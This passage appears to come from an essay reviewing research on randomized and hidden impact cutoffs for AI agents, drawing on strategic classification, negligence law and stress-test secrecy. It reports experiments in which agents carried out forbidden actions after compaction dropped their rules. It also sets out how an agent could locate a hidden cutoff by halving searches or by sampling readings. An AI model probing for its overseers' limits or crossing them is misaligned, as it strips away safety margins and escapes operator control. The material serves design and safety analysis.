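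Braverman and Garg therefore judge a rule by its efficiency, which is its accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend on gaming. With one applicant at each score, qualified applicants waste 1 unit of effort under the cutoff of 52. Suppose the Jury instead rejects everyone up to 48, accepts an applicant at 49 with probability 1/3 and one at 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone from 51 up. Gaining a point then raises an applicant's chances by no more than the effort it takes, so nobody games their score. The Jury makes two thirds of a mistake on average, which is less than the 1 unit of effort saved.

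Their main theorem generalizes this by showing that, under mild conditions on the costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to move. The proof starts from any efficient rule and calculates the best payoff each applicant could get by moving, which is the probability of acceptance they would reach minus the cost of getting there. The Jury then accepts each applicant with a probability equal to that payoff, without their having to move. Nobody gains by moving anymore, unqualified applicants get in no more often than before, and qualified applicants lose no more in probability than they save in effort.

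According to a footnote in the paper, the theorem fails if the Jury gives applicants' wasted effort less weight than its own mistakes. In the example, a Jury that gives effort less than two thirds of the weight it gives mistakes does better with the published cutoff of 52, which produces no mistakes. A designer who fears a catastrophe is surely in this position, since approving a catastrophic plan is far worse than making harmless agents waste some effort.

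Randomness can also improve accuracy. Braverman and Garg give a case with only two scores, 1 and 2, and half the applicants at each. Only those at 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Every fixed rule is right only half the time, because the Jury cannot set a cutoff above 2. If the Jury instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, nobody moves and it is right 75% of the time.

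These results are about applicants, who want to be above the cutoff, whereas an agent wants its impact reading to be below it. For an agent, gaming means spending effort to lower the reading without lowering its true impact. A rule that leaves nobody a reason to game would therefore leave agents no reason to disguise their impact. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't make them stop any further from the threshold, because the theorem doesn't cover real changes in impact, such as an agent going from 40 to 50.

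Publishing a lower cutoff to allow for some disguise corresponds to raising the bar from 50 to 52. The example with two scores corresponds to disguise being so easy that no cutoff above zero allows for it. Randomness could help there, but the Jury still accepts half of the unqualified applicants. The equivalent here would be approving half of all catastrophic plans, which nobody would want.

### The temptation to go back to a sharp cutoff

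Once the Jury has persuaded everyone not to move, it can see their true scores. It would then do best to break its promise and accept exactly those with 50 or more, which removes the remaining two thirds of a mistake. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation always arises when a randomized rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. Applicants who expect the Jury to give in will start gaming again, so the rule works only if the Jury can commit to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes the same conflict in a model where a designer responds to data that people can manipulate. The best decision after people have acted differs from the best one to announce beforehand, because the announcement affects what they do.

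The designer of an impact lottery faces a similar problem. Suppose the agent stops at 50, the cutoff is drawn at 45, and everyone can see that 50 did no harm. Imposing the penalty may mean switching off a useful system, while waiving it has no immediate downside. But if the agent expects the designer to waive it, the expected penalty no longer rises with the agent's impact. The designer never faces this choice under a published cutoff, as long as the agent obeys it. But if a lottery lets the agent stop within the range of possible cutoffs, the choice will sometimes arise, because an agent that stops at 50 incurs a penalty a quarter of the time.

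Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to what the Jury sees, since it is easier to restrict someone's information than to make them ignore it. In the case with two scores, if applicants at 1 look like applicants at 2 half the time, the Jury can accept everyone who looks like a 2 and be right 75% of the time. The same method works for impact. If a device adds a random error from −20 to 20 to each reading and the designer keeps a fixed cutoff at 60, the agent faces the same slope from 40 to 80. The designer cannot tell which penalties are undeserved and so has less reason to waive any. However, the designer also knows less about how much impact the agent is having.

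### Randomizing between different rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features, with a new rule drawn for every decision. The best randomized rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because randomizing includes the option of choosing a single rule every time. They also claim that it is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rules still make some mistakes and two of them differ so much that no single way of altering one's features is the best response to both. Intuitively, if one rule uses income and another uses savings, an applicant may be able to fake only one of the two.

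However, the proof assumes that the alteration that is best for applicants also causes the most mistakes. This isn't true when qualified applicants have to alter their scores to get in, as they do with the cutoff of 52. Suppose that raising a score costs 0.35 per unit and that an applicant at 50 is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. This applicant gets in with a cutoff of 52 but not with 53, and either decision is wrong half the time. An applicant at 51 moves to 52 under one rule and to 53 under the other, so both conditions hold. Yet no rule, randomized or not, can be right about the applicant at 50 more than half the time. The theorem needs a further assumption, roughly that gaming always leads to mistakes.

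That assumption is more plausible for agents that disguise their impact. A designer might therefore choose at random between two impact measures, one based on physical changes and one on the agent's power, hoping that the agent can fool only one of them. But applying both measures and penalizing an agent that exceeds either limit would catch everything the random choice would catch. Choosing at random makes sense mainly when applying both every time would take too many resources.

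Some results even favor announcing the draw before people respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies a rule-setter who learns from a long series of applicants chosen by an adversary. If applicants know only the probabilities, the adversary can force the rule-setter to make more mistakes than the best fixed rule would, and these extra mistakes grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the rule-setter reveals each draw first, the extra mistakes grow more slowly. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) reduces that growth to about the square root of the number of applicants, the same rate as when nobody games the rule.

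This advantage doesn't carry over to impact. Ahmadi and colleagues get their improvement partly by occasionally announcing that everyone will be accepted, so that applicants have no reason to hide their true features. The equivalent here would be an episode without penalties, in which the agent goes to 100. Revealing the cutoff also removes the slope in the expected penalty. With cutoffs between 40 and 80 and a large enough penalty, an agent that knows each cutoff goes right up to it and averages an impact of 60, whereas an agent that doesn't know the cutoff stops at 40 every time.

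### Compared with a lower published cutoff

The simplest alternative to a lottery over 40 to 80 is a published cutoff at 40. Under either one, an agent that gains 1 for every unit of impact and keeps its gains stops at 40 if the penalty is more than 60, the same condition as when the threshold was unknown.

A more general argument covers any lottery and any attitude to risk. Suppose a lottery leads an agent to stop at 50, and the designer replaces it with a published cutoff at 50 and the same penalty. Stopping at 50 is now at least as good for the agent as before, because it no longer risks a penalty there. Going further is at least as bad as before, because the agent now incurs the penalty for certain. So it has no reason to go past 50, and the designer never has to penalize it for harmless behavior.

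This argument assumes that the designer knows where the lottery would make the agent stop, which is harder to know when agents differ. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) examines this problem in negligence law, under which people pay for accidents if they took less care than the law requires. When everyone knows the required level, people with very different costs of care all take exactly that much. When the level is uncertain, they take different amounts, and those with higher costs take less care.

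The table shows the same effect for three agents whose gains start at different levels and fall steadily to zero at 100. The penalty is 20 throughout.

| Gain from the first unit | Cutoff published at 40 | Cutoff published at 50 | Lottery over 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | stops at 40 | stops at 50 | stops at 40 |
| 1.0 | stops at 40 | stops at 50 | stops at 50 |
| 1.2 | goes to 100 | stops at 50 | stops at 58 |

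A published cutoff at 40 is too strict for such a small penalty, because the keenest agent would rather take the penalty and go to 100. The lottery keeps all three agents below 60 and makes the least keen stop at 40. No single published cutoff does both here. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci say that a spread in behavior can be a benefit, since it makes sense for people to take less care if they find care more burdensome. With catastrophes, the spread is mostly a drawback, because the agent that goes furthest determines whether the catastrophe happens, and it may be keen only because its goal is wrong. The published cutoff at 50 restrains that agent more than the lottery does.

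A designer who does want the spread can usually get it without a lottery, by publishing a penalty of half a unit for every unit of impact between 40 and 80. A risk-neutral agent will treat this exactly like the lottery. The lottery has an advantage if the only available penalty is all or nothing, as shutdown is, because a 25% chance of shutdown is the closest the designer can get to a quarter of the penalty.

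A lottery deters an agent somewhat more if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose an agent is so risk-averse that a one-in-four chance of losing 20 is as bad for it as a certain loss of about 9.5. If its gain starts at 1, it stops at 40 under the lottery but would go to 50 under the sliding penalty. However, a published cutoff at 40 would also stop it there, and an agent trained to maximize its average reward has no reason to be risk-averse about that reward.

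Economists have found a similar trade-off in pay schemes. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, when only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer randomly chooses which task to reward more, a risk-averse worker does some of both to be safe. This can beat all the simple transparent schemes they consider, in which pay rises linearly with performance on each task. But some transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge or isn't risk-averse enough, because the worker demands higher pay for bearing the extra risk. They add that a more complicated published scheme could give the same incentives at lower cost, though workers might not understand it.

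Other findings also depend on what the designer randomizes. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings (2024)* gives conditions under which random ratings strengthen the incentive to meet a higher minimum standard. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design (2025)*, randomizing the order of tests never helps deter manipulation.

### Keeping every cutoff below the threshold

Randomizing the cutoff changes where the penalty starts, but the catastrophe still happens at the same threshold. If the true threshold is at 70, a quarter of the draws from 40 to 80 are above it. On those draws, an agent can cause the catastrophe without exceeding the cutoff.

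The danger is greatest when the rule stops the agent at the cutoff but adds no further penalty. The agent has nothing to lose by carrying on until it is stopped, and in one draw out of four the cutoff comes too late. If a new cutoff is drawn for each of ten episodes, the chance that at least one comes too late is about 94%. Using a single draw for all ten lowers the chance to 25%, which is still far too high.

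The designer must therefore keep the whole lottery below the lowest plausible threshold, with a margin for measurement error. If that threshold is 70 and true impact may be 5% higher than the reading, the highest cutoff should be about 66. A lottery still 40 units wide would then run from 26 to 66, and a heavy penalty would hold the agent at 26. A designer who is confident that 66 is safe could instead publish a cutoff of 50, which is 16 units lower, and get almost twice as much impact from the agent.

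## Concealing the cutoff

A designer can also fix the cutoff at a single value and hide that value from the agent. Unlike in a lottery, nothing is left to chance. The cutoff might be 60 in every episode, and it is uncertain only because the agent doesn't know it. Anything the agent learns about the cutoff stays true until the designer moves it.

### Informed, unsure and unaware agents

What concealment does depends on how much the agent knows:

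- An informed agent knows where the cutoff is.
- An unsure agent knows that there is a cutoff, but not where.
- An unaware agent doesn't know that there is a cutoff at all.

Suppose again that the agent gains 1 per unit of impact and keeps its gains. With a cutoff at 60 and a penalty of 70, the informed agent stops at 60. The unaware agent goes to 100 however large the penalty is, because it doesn't expect one. Only the unsure agent has a reason to stop short of the cutoff. If it thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, it stops at 40, just as it would under a lottery over that range.

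An agent can also doubt whether there is a cutoff. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that one exists, it expects a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 600 rather than 60 to keep the agent at 40. A designer who wants caution should therefore hide the cutoff's value but make it very clear that a cutoff exists.

Concealing the cutoff also gives the designer less control. In a lottery, the designer chooses the odds and can announce them, but with a hidden cutoff the agent has to guess them. If the cutoff is perfectly secret, moving it from 60 to 50 doesn't change what the agent does, only whether it incurs the penalty. For example, an agent that guesses the cutoff is between 70 and 90 will stop at 70 at the earliest, which is past the cutoff in either case.

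Concealment also cannot keep this kind of agent from crossing the cutoff if knowing the cutoff would not. Suppose an agent stops at 50 because it is unsure where the cutoff is. If it knew the cutoff was at 60, it could stop there and gain more, as with a known threshold, so it still would not cross. This is true whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Concealment can, however, add a margin for error.

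In some other settings, precise information can make catastrophe more likely. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) models players who cannot observe a system's state directly and who switch to behavior that may destroy it permanently, such as a revolt, once they become pessimistic enough. Vague information keeps their beliefs near the starting point, while precise information sometimes triggers the switch, so secrecy makes survival more likely. But this result requires that some belief triggers the dangerous behavior and that players cannot gather their own information. The first condition fails for an agent that would stop short of any threshold it knew about.

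### The price of opacity

The usual case for secrecy is that people cannot game a rule they don't know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they try anyway. A bank hides its lending rule, and each applicant infers a rule from some earlier applicants and their results, then changes their own application to satisfy it. The bank uses a rule designed for applicants who know it, in the hope that their guesses will be close enough. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when it hides this rule minus its error rate when it publishes the same rule.

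A small wrong guess can have a large effect. Suppose loan applicants are qualified if they start with a score of at least 50, and will raise their score by up to 20 points to get a loan. The bank sets the bar at 70. If applicants know this, everyone who starts at 50 or above reaches it, nobody below 50 tries, and the bank makes no mistakes. If they think the bar is 69, everyone who starts at 49 or above aims for 69, and the bank rejects every qualified applicant who started between 50 and 69. If they think it is 71, only those who start at 50 give up, and the other qualified applicants still get in. Guessing too low does far more damage because applicants stop once they think they have reached the bar.

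Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the bank's error rate whenever it changes the result for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under the published rule. In their model, secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Some of these rejections correct mistakes, but no more than the published rule made. If the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 15%, at most 5 points are corrections and at least 10 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 5 points. Secrecy can also reduce errors, as it did in one simulation that mixed two overlapping groups of applicants, however many examples the applicants had.

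The main experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, each described by six features such as available credit, and took the platform's own risk grades as the truth. When the bank published its rule, its accuracy was about the same as the 84% that an ordinary rule achieves when nobody games it. Hiding the rule lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, the bank rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published rule.

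These applicants treat their guess as certain, so the price of opacity measures the effect of bad guesses and doesn't show whether uncertainty makes anyone careful. A variant in the appendix comes closer to testing this, because applicants spend extra effort to exceed the bar they have inferred. This closed the gap, but only when applicants had about 1,000 examples, which left them with little uncertainty about the cutoff, and when the extra effort equaled 10% of the most an applicant would ever spend.

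An agent that guesses the cutoff too high is like an applicant who guesses the bar too low, but the consequences depend on how the cutoff works. If operators measure a plan's impact beforehand and block it when it exceeds the cutoff, they lose one useful plan to the wrong guess. Secrecy then looks better than its error rate suggests, because blocking a harmless plan is much less serious than approving a catastrophic one. If the designer can only penalize the agent afterwards, the same wrong guess means the agent has already exceeded the cutoff.

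The bank's underlying problem is that it cannot predict how people will respond to a rule they haven't seen. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank could learn a good hidden rule if it could predict these responses. The designer of an AI agent can probably make such predictions more easily, because they can run the same agent many times in simulation before relying on it.

### Changing a hidden rule

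Rules also change, and changing them does more harm when they are secret. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision-maker that judges a long series of applicants and corrects its rule as it discovers mistakes. Applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as students look up a university's past admission scores. The latest earlier rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the next γ², and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the more the older rules count.

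Hiding each rule instead of publishing it multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some situations and by about k_in in others, where k_in is the largest number of different starting points that applicants can make look the same. Ignoring constants, the memory factor, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The paper gives an algorithm that keeps the total increase to roughly the product of the two factors.

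The factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants keep responding to old rules. Even after the decision-maker adopts the right rule, it keeps making mistakes until that rule makes up most of the applicants' average. After a long history, this takes 7 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 69 rounds if γ is 0.99.

The factor of k_in arises because the decision-maker learns less from its mistakes when applicants can't see the rule. Applicants who can see that they have no chance usually don't bother to disguise themselves, so a decision-maker who wrongly rejects one finds out what a qualified applicant looks like. If the rule is hidden, they may disguise themselves anyway. When three kinds of applicant can all take on the same appearance, the decision-maker learns that it has made a mistake, but not which kind it should have accepted.

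These are worst cases, in which an adversary picks the applicants and the decision-maker doesn't randomize. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it. Even so, the number of mistakes can grow without limit, with only two candidate rules, if applicants use certain common learning algorithms, which occasionally try an option that looks second best.

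The problem of memory carries over to an impact limit. If a designer learns that the catastrophe may begin at 55 and moves a concealed cutoff from 60 to 50, an agent that has worked out the old cutoff from experience will carry on at 60 until it notices the change. Announcing the new cutoff would bring it down to 50 at once. The paper's algorithm leaves each rule in place until it has made a number of mistakes, 12 if γ is 0.9, so that applicants can catch up. Near a catastrophe, 12 such mistakes would be too dangerous. The problem of lost information matters less, because it comes from applicants disguising themselves, and the main concern with an agent is its actual impact.

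### Disclosing part of the rule

A designer can also tell the agent something about the cutoff without revealing it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies this with applicants who are unsure of the cutoff. The applicants share a belief about where it might be, and weigh the chance of acceptance against the effort of raising their score. The decision-maker can truthfully rule out some of the possible cutoffs.

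In one of their examples, with the scores rescaled, an unqualified applicant is at 0 and a qualified one is at 40. Acceptance is worth 100 points of effort. The bar is at 50, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance it is at 10, a 10% chance it is at 50 and a 70% chance it is at 70.

- If the decision-maker publishes the bar, the unqualified applicant climbs to 50 and gets in.
- If it reveals nothing, the unqualified applicant climbs to 70 to be safe and also gets in.
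- If it reveals only that the bar isn't at 70, the unqualified applicant settles for 10, which now seems to have a two-thirds chance of being enough, and fails. The qualified applicant finds it worthwhile to go from 40 to 50 and gets in.

In another example, keeping applicants unsure which of two bars applies raises accuracy from 55% to 100%. This result depends on what the applicants already believe. They already think the bar is at one of these two places, so the decision-maker only has to withhold which one, and this works because they assign 90% probability to the wrong one.

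Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in general, revealing nothing about the bar never lets in more unqualified applicants than publishing it. They show too that no partial disclosure turns away fewer qualified applicants than publishing the bar does. This fits the loan model, where the only effect of secrecy is more rejections.

A third result needs care when applied to impact. If applicants think every cutoff in some range is equally likely, and the range is wider than the effort that acceptance is worth to them, none of them will put in effort to be accepted, because each point of effort outweighs the extra chance it brings. This is welcome to a decision-maker who worries about gaming, but it is a danger with an agent near an impact limit, because a wide range weakens the deterrent just as it does in a lottery.

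Narrowing the range can therefore make an agent more careful. Suppose the cutoff is concealed at 55, and the agent believes it lies between 40 and 80. The agent with falling gains and a penalty of 20 then stops at 50, as it did under a lottery over that range. If the designer truthfully adds that the cutoff isn't above 60, each unit of impact beyond 40 adds twice as much to the expected penalty, and the agent stops at 40, whereas an agent that knew the cutoff would go to 55.

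Partial disclosure can therefore keep an agent further from the threshold than full disclosure or none, although publishing a cutoff of 40 would have had the same effect here. The designer also has to know what the agent believes, and even then, finding the best disclosure is computationally hard in general. The applicants in the model take what they hear at face value, whereas a clever agent might ask why the designer chose to rule out 60 to 80 in particular.

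### Agents that have lost the rule

Experiments with language models mostly involve unaware agents. An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can process at once, so software replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out rules that the agent was following.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this deliberately in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. They gave five models ordinary tasks in 16 simulated domains, for a total of 1,800 runs. In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for rolling a failed system back to an earlier version, but was not allowed to carry it out. If a check failed, it had to wait for the person in charge. The check always failed, and a rollback tool then became available. One model asked for permission when the summary included the prohibition, but went ahead when the summary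 mentioned only the goal, the failed check and the available rollback.

The table shows how often agents broke a rule when the forbidden action was available.

| Domains | Runs per condition | Rule kept | Rule dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 300 | 9% | 55% |
| Ten others | 250 | 0% | 62% |
| Four of those ten, with a summary in both conditions | 100 | 0% | 87% |

The 87% figure comes from runs in the row above, limited to the four domains where agents broke the rules most often. The last row shows that shortening the record is harmless if the rule survives. In the ten domains, the rate with the rule dropped ranged from 30% to 92%, depending on the model. Some agents asked for approval even though nothing they could see required it, so they may have suspected a limit existed.

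Dropping the rule also left these agents with a broader task. Their original instructions were to prepare a plan, but the summary listed the goal as getting the system working again. An agent that reads only this summary has little reason to think it is overstepping, so its behavior gives no evidence about how an agent acts when it knows there is a limit but has to guess where it is.

This can happen without anyone deliberately removing the rule. Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran seven models through 1,323 episodes and found no violations when a rule survived compaction and a violation rate of 38% when it didn't. The increase in violations was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for hard safety norms. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports the same weakness in agents built on leading models during long tasks, where compaction keeps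 what the agent can read again from disk and drops some of the rules it cannot. An impact limit is the kind of local rule that could disappear this way. A designer who conceals the number has to keep reminding the agent that a limit exists, or the agent will forget the limit altogether.

### How to test an unsure agent

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) offers a usable template, adapting a well-known psychological test for language models. In the original test, people earn a little money each time they pump up a virtual balloon, but every balloon bursts at an unknown point, and they then lose the money earned on it. The researchers tell a model the reward per pump and that the balloon will burst at some point, but not when, and ask how many pumps it would make.

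To test concealment, experimenters would need a task in which the agent can do more or less of something, such as deleting old files to free up storage, and in which more is always more useful. The hidden limit would be 60 in every run. They would then tell different groups of agents

- that the limit is 60
- that there is a limit, and what happens to an agent that crosses it, but not where it is
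- nothing about a limit
- that the limit is 40.

If uncertainty produces caution, agents that know only that a limit exists should stop further below 60 than agents that know the number. The comparison with a stated limit of 40 matters more, because concealment is worth using only if it reduces crossings for the same amount of useful work, or allows more work for the same number of crossings.

To make the results easier to interpret, experimenters could ask each agent beforehand where it thinks the limit is, since an agent that stops at 30 may be cautious or may have guessed that the limit is 30. They could also move the hidden limit to 50 or 70 in some runs. Agents that get no feedback should behave the same as before, and if their stopping point follows the limit, information about it has leaked. Finally, experimenters could vary the loss, because a burst balloon costs only the money in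 it, and an agent with so little to lose may reasonably take large risks.

### What secrecy costs

The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and for years it kept parts of its models secret. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) use a theoretical model to show that banks game the test if it is revealed, but that secrecy can make them avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing. The regulator could solve this by making the test easier, though some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk. An AI agent that is unsure of its threshold may similarly leave useful work undone. If it stops at 40 when 55 was safe, it gives up more than a quarter of what it could have achieved.

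In a 2016 speech cited in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued that full disclosure would let banks take risks where the stress-test models were weak. The Fed has since moved toward disclosure. In September 2026 its board voted 6 to 1 for reforms that include asking for public comment on the test's scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and, with it, the banks' resilience (Bao Yilong, 2026, *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 Votes to 1*).

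Secrecy also leads agents to misjudge the cutoff. An agent that guesses too low wastes useful capacity, and one that guesses too high is penalized for a mistake it had no way to avoid. Operators will also find the penalty hard to interpret, because an agent can incur it either by ignoring the cutoff or by misjudging it.

An agent that is unsure of the limit can't check its own compliance either. It cannot report that it has used 48 of its 60 units, warn its operators that a task won't fit within the limit, or ask for an exception before it needs one. Ghalme and colleagues describe a borrower who changes her application and wrongly believes that she now qualifies. An agent in her position would sincerely assure its operators that it was within the limit when it had exceeded it.

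Finally, secrecy protects the designer from criticism. Decision-makers who benefit from secrecy can be expected to exaggerate the danger of gaming, and secrecy can hide their own lapses, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out. This is a particular problem with an AI agent that can search the web, because the designer can't publish the cutoff for outside experts, who might notice if it were too high, without also giving it to the agent.

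## How an agent can find the line

A hidden cutoff or an uncertain threshold makes an agent careful only while the agent stays uncertain. In the examples so far, the agent couldn't easily find out more. A capable agent often can, and the stakes that make it careful also give it a reason to try.

### What the answer is worth

The agent that loses everything plus a further 60 units in a catastrophe stops at 20 if it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. It then expects to gain 4 units. If it knew the threshold, it would go exactly that far and average 50 units. Knowing the threshold is therefore worth 46 units to it, more than eleven times what it expects to gain without knowing.

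Knowing where the threshold lies is worth more to the agent when crossing it brings a larger further loss. With no further loss, the same agent expects 25 units without knowing the threshold, so knowing it is worth another 25. With a further loss of 100 or more, the agent does nothing, so knowing is worth the full 50. The agent gives up more when uncertainty makes it more cautious, so it can gain more by ending the uncertainty.

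The same pattern holds for agents that keep their gains and face only a penalty. If the cutoff could be anywhere from 40 to 80, knowing where it is has no value when the penalty is 20, because the agent goes to 100 regardless. The knowledge is worth about 11 units when the penalty is 50, and 20 units when the penalty is 60 or more.

Even a rough answer helps. Suppose the agent that loses everything learns only whether the threshold is above 50. If it is, the agent goes to 50 and stops there without risk; otherwise it stays at 0. It now expects 25 units instead of 4, and its chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 20% to zero.

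If the agent can learn where the threshold is from a safe source, everyone benefits, including a designer who doesn't know either. But this causes a problem when the designer was relying on the agent's uncertainty for a safety margin. An agent that stopped at 40 because it was unsure of a cutoff at 60 will go to 60 once it learns where the cutoff is, removing the 20 units that allowed for errors in the measure.

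### Searching by halving

An agent that can survive crossing the line can find it by trial. Suppose a hidden cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 100 and stays the same from one episode to the next, and the agent receives a penalty whenever it goes past the cutoff. The agent tries 50 first. If it is penalized, it tries 25 next; otherwise it tries 75. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it to less than one unit. If the cutoff is 60, the agent tests 50, 75, 62.5, 56.3, 59.4, 60.9 and 60.2. Four of these tests bring a penalty, and after the last one the agent knows the cutoff is between 59.4 and 60.2.

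Wrong answers slow the search less than one might expect. Operators may overlook a violation, for example, or penalize a harmless run. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, the agent needs at least about

log₂(100) / (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

tests. The top of this fraction is the information it takes to pick out one unit in 100, and the bottom is the information in one answer. A real search needs somewhat more tests than this theoretical minimum.

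| Wrong answers | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 30% | 56 |
| 45% | 920 |

Errors hide the cutoff well only when wrong answers are almost as common as right ones, and at that error rate the penalty does little to deter the agent from crossing. If 45% of answers are wrong, the agent incurs a penalty 45% of the time below the cutoff and 55% of the time above it.

Whether an agent gains by searching for the cutoff depends on the penalty and on how long the cutoff lasts. If the penalty is 70 units and the agent believes the cutoff is between 40 and 80, a cautious agent would stay at 40. Finding the cutoff takes six tests, which bring three penalties on average, a loss of 210 units. But the tests have an average impact of 60, so the agent gains 120 units more from them than from six episodes at 40. It recovers the other 90 in about five more episodes by working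 at an average of 60 instead of 40. The agent therefore gains by searching if it expects the same cutoff to last for more than about eleven episodes. If the designer draws a new cutoff for every episode, the agent can't find it by testing across episodes.

Failing a test can also have much milder consequences than this. If operators review plans in advance and only reject those above the cutoff, an agent that fails a test just has to write another plan. The search can even happen during training, without the agent intending it. Reinforcement learning repeats a task many thousands of times and strengthens whatever behavior earned the most reward, so a model may learn to stop just below the cutoff without ever reasoning about where it is.

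The search is dangerous because the agent may cause the catastrophe while looking for the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is at 60 and the true threshold is at 70. The agent's second test, at 75, causes the catastrophe. If the designer had published the cutoff, the agent would have had no reason to run that test.

### Taking readings of the threshold

When crossing the threshold is irreversible, searching by halving is reckless, because the first test, at 50, has an even chance of crossing it. The agent can only approach from below, and small steps are no safer overall than one jump to the same level. To find out where the threshold is without crossing it, the agent needs some other signal.

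Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study an agent that learns about unknown safety thresholds from random samples, such as a self-driving car in a foreign country with unfamiliar traffic laws. The agent acts over T episodes of H steps. After every action it observes its reward, its contribution to each of several safety requirements, and a sample of each requirement's threshold. The samples vary at random around an average that the agent doesn't know. Each requirement sets a minimum, such as a minimum amount of safety, so a cautious agent assumes that the threshold is high. If the threshold were a maximum, such as a limit on impact, a cautious agent would assume that it is low.

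The agent estimates the threshold by averaging the samples it got when it took the same action in the same situation. It uses only recent episodes, but the window grows over time. At episode t it covers the last γt episodes, where γ is a fixed number of at most 1. Zuo and He prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the estimates is off by more than

H √(4 ln(mSAHT/δ) / N),

where N is the number of relevant visits in the window, m is the number of requirements, and S and A are the numbers of possible states and actions. Four times as many visits therefore halve the possible error. The bound starts out very loose. With one requirement, 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ at 5%, it says nothing useful until the agent has made 74 visits, and it takes about 7,400 visits to bring the error down to 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The growing window is meant for thresholds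 that change, but the proof treats the average as fixed, so the bound doesn't cover a threshold that drifts.

The learning algorithm, SPOT, sets a penalty for falling short of each requirement. It raises the penalty when the agent's current plan seems likely to miss the requirement and lowers it when there is room to spare. The agent adds the possible error to its estimate of the threshold in the pessimistic variant and subtracts it in the optimistic one. Zuo and He conclude that pessimism leads to fewer violations but less reward. They prove that, for both variants, the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, the same rate that earlier algorithms achieve when they know the thresholds. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 could thus multiply the total violation by ten while reducing the average violation per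 episode to a tenth.

That result is good when violations are minor, such as a car sometimes braking too late for comfort, but weak when they are catastrophes, because the total can keep growing and a single violation may be too many. The paper's measure of violation also lets good episodes cancel out bad ones. For example, an agent that misses a requirement by 10 in half its episodes and exceeds it by 10 in the other half has a total violation of zero.

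This is hard to apply to catastrophes, mainly because it assumes that the agent sees samples of the threshold directly, as a driver reads speed limit signs. No instrument gives such readings for a catastrophe. The assumption does fit a lottery whose designer reveals each cutoff afterwards, perhaps to justify a penalty. If the designer draws cutoffs from 40 to 80 and has revealed 20 of them, the lowest will be about 42 on average, so the agent will have nearly found the bottom of the range.

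### Learning the limit from people's judgments

An agent can also learn a limit from human judgments, without being shown the limit or the costs that count toward it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), people compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe. A cost model learns from these judgments to score every run, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The agent maximizes its reward while keeping the average score of its runs at or below zero.

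The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which puts the chance that people prefer run 1 to run 2 at 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)), where C₁ and C₂ are the estimated costs. It ranks runs well but tends to underestimate the costs of the worst ones. A robot that bumps into one obstacle is likely to bump into more, so a few runs have very high costs. An agent that underestimates these costs treats its average cost as within the limit when it isn't. Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe runs well above zero during training instead of just above it.

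The table gives the true average costs in three navigation tasks for simulated robots.

| Task | Limit | Agent trained on the true costs and limit | Limit inferred, with dead zone | Limit inferred, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

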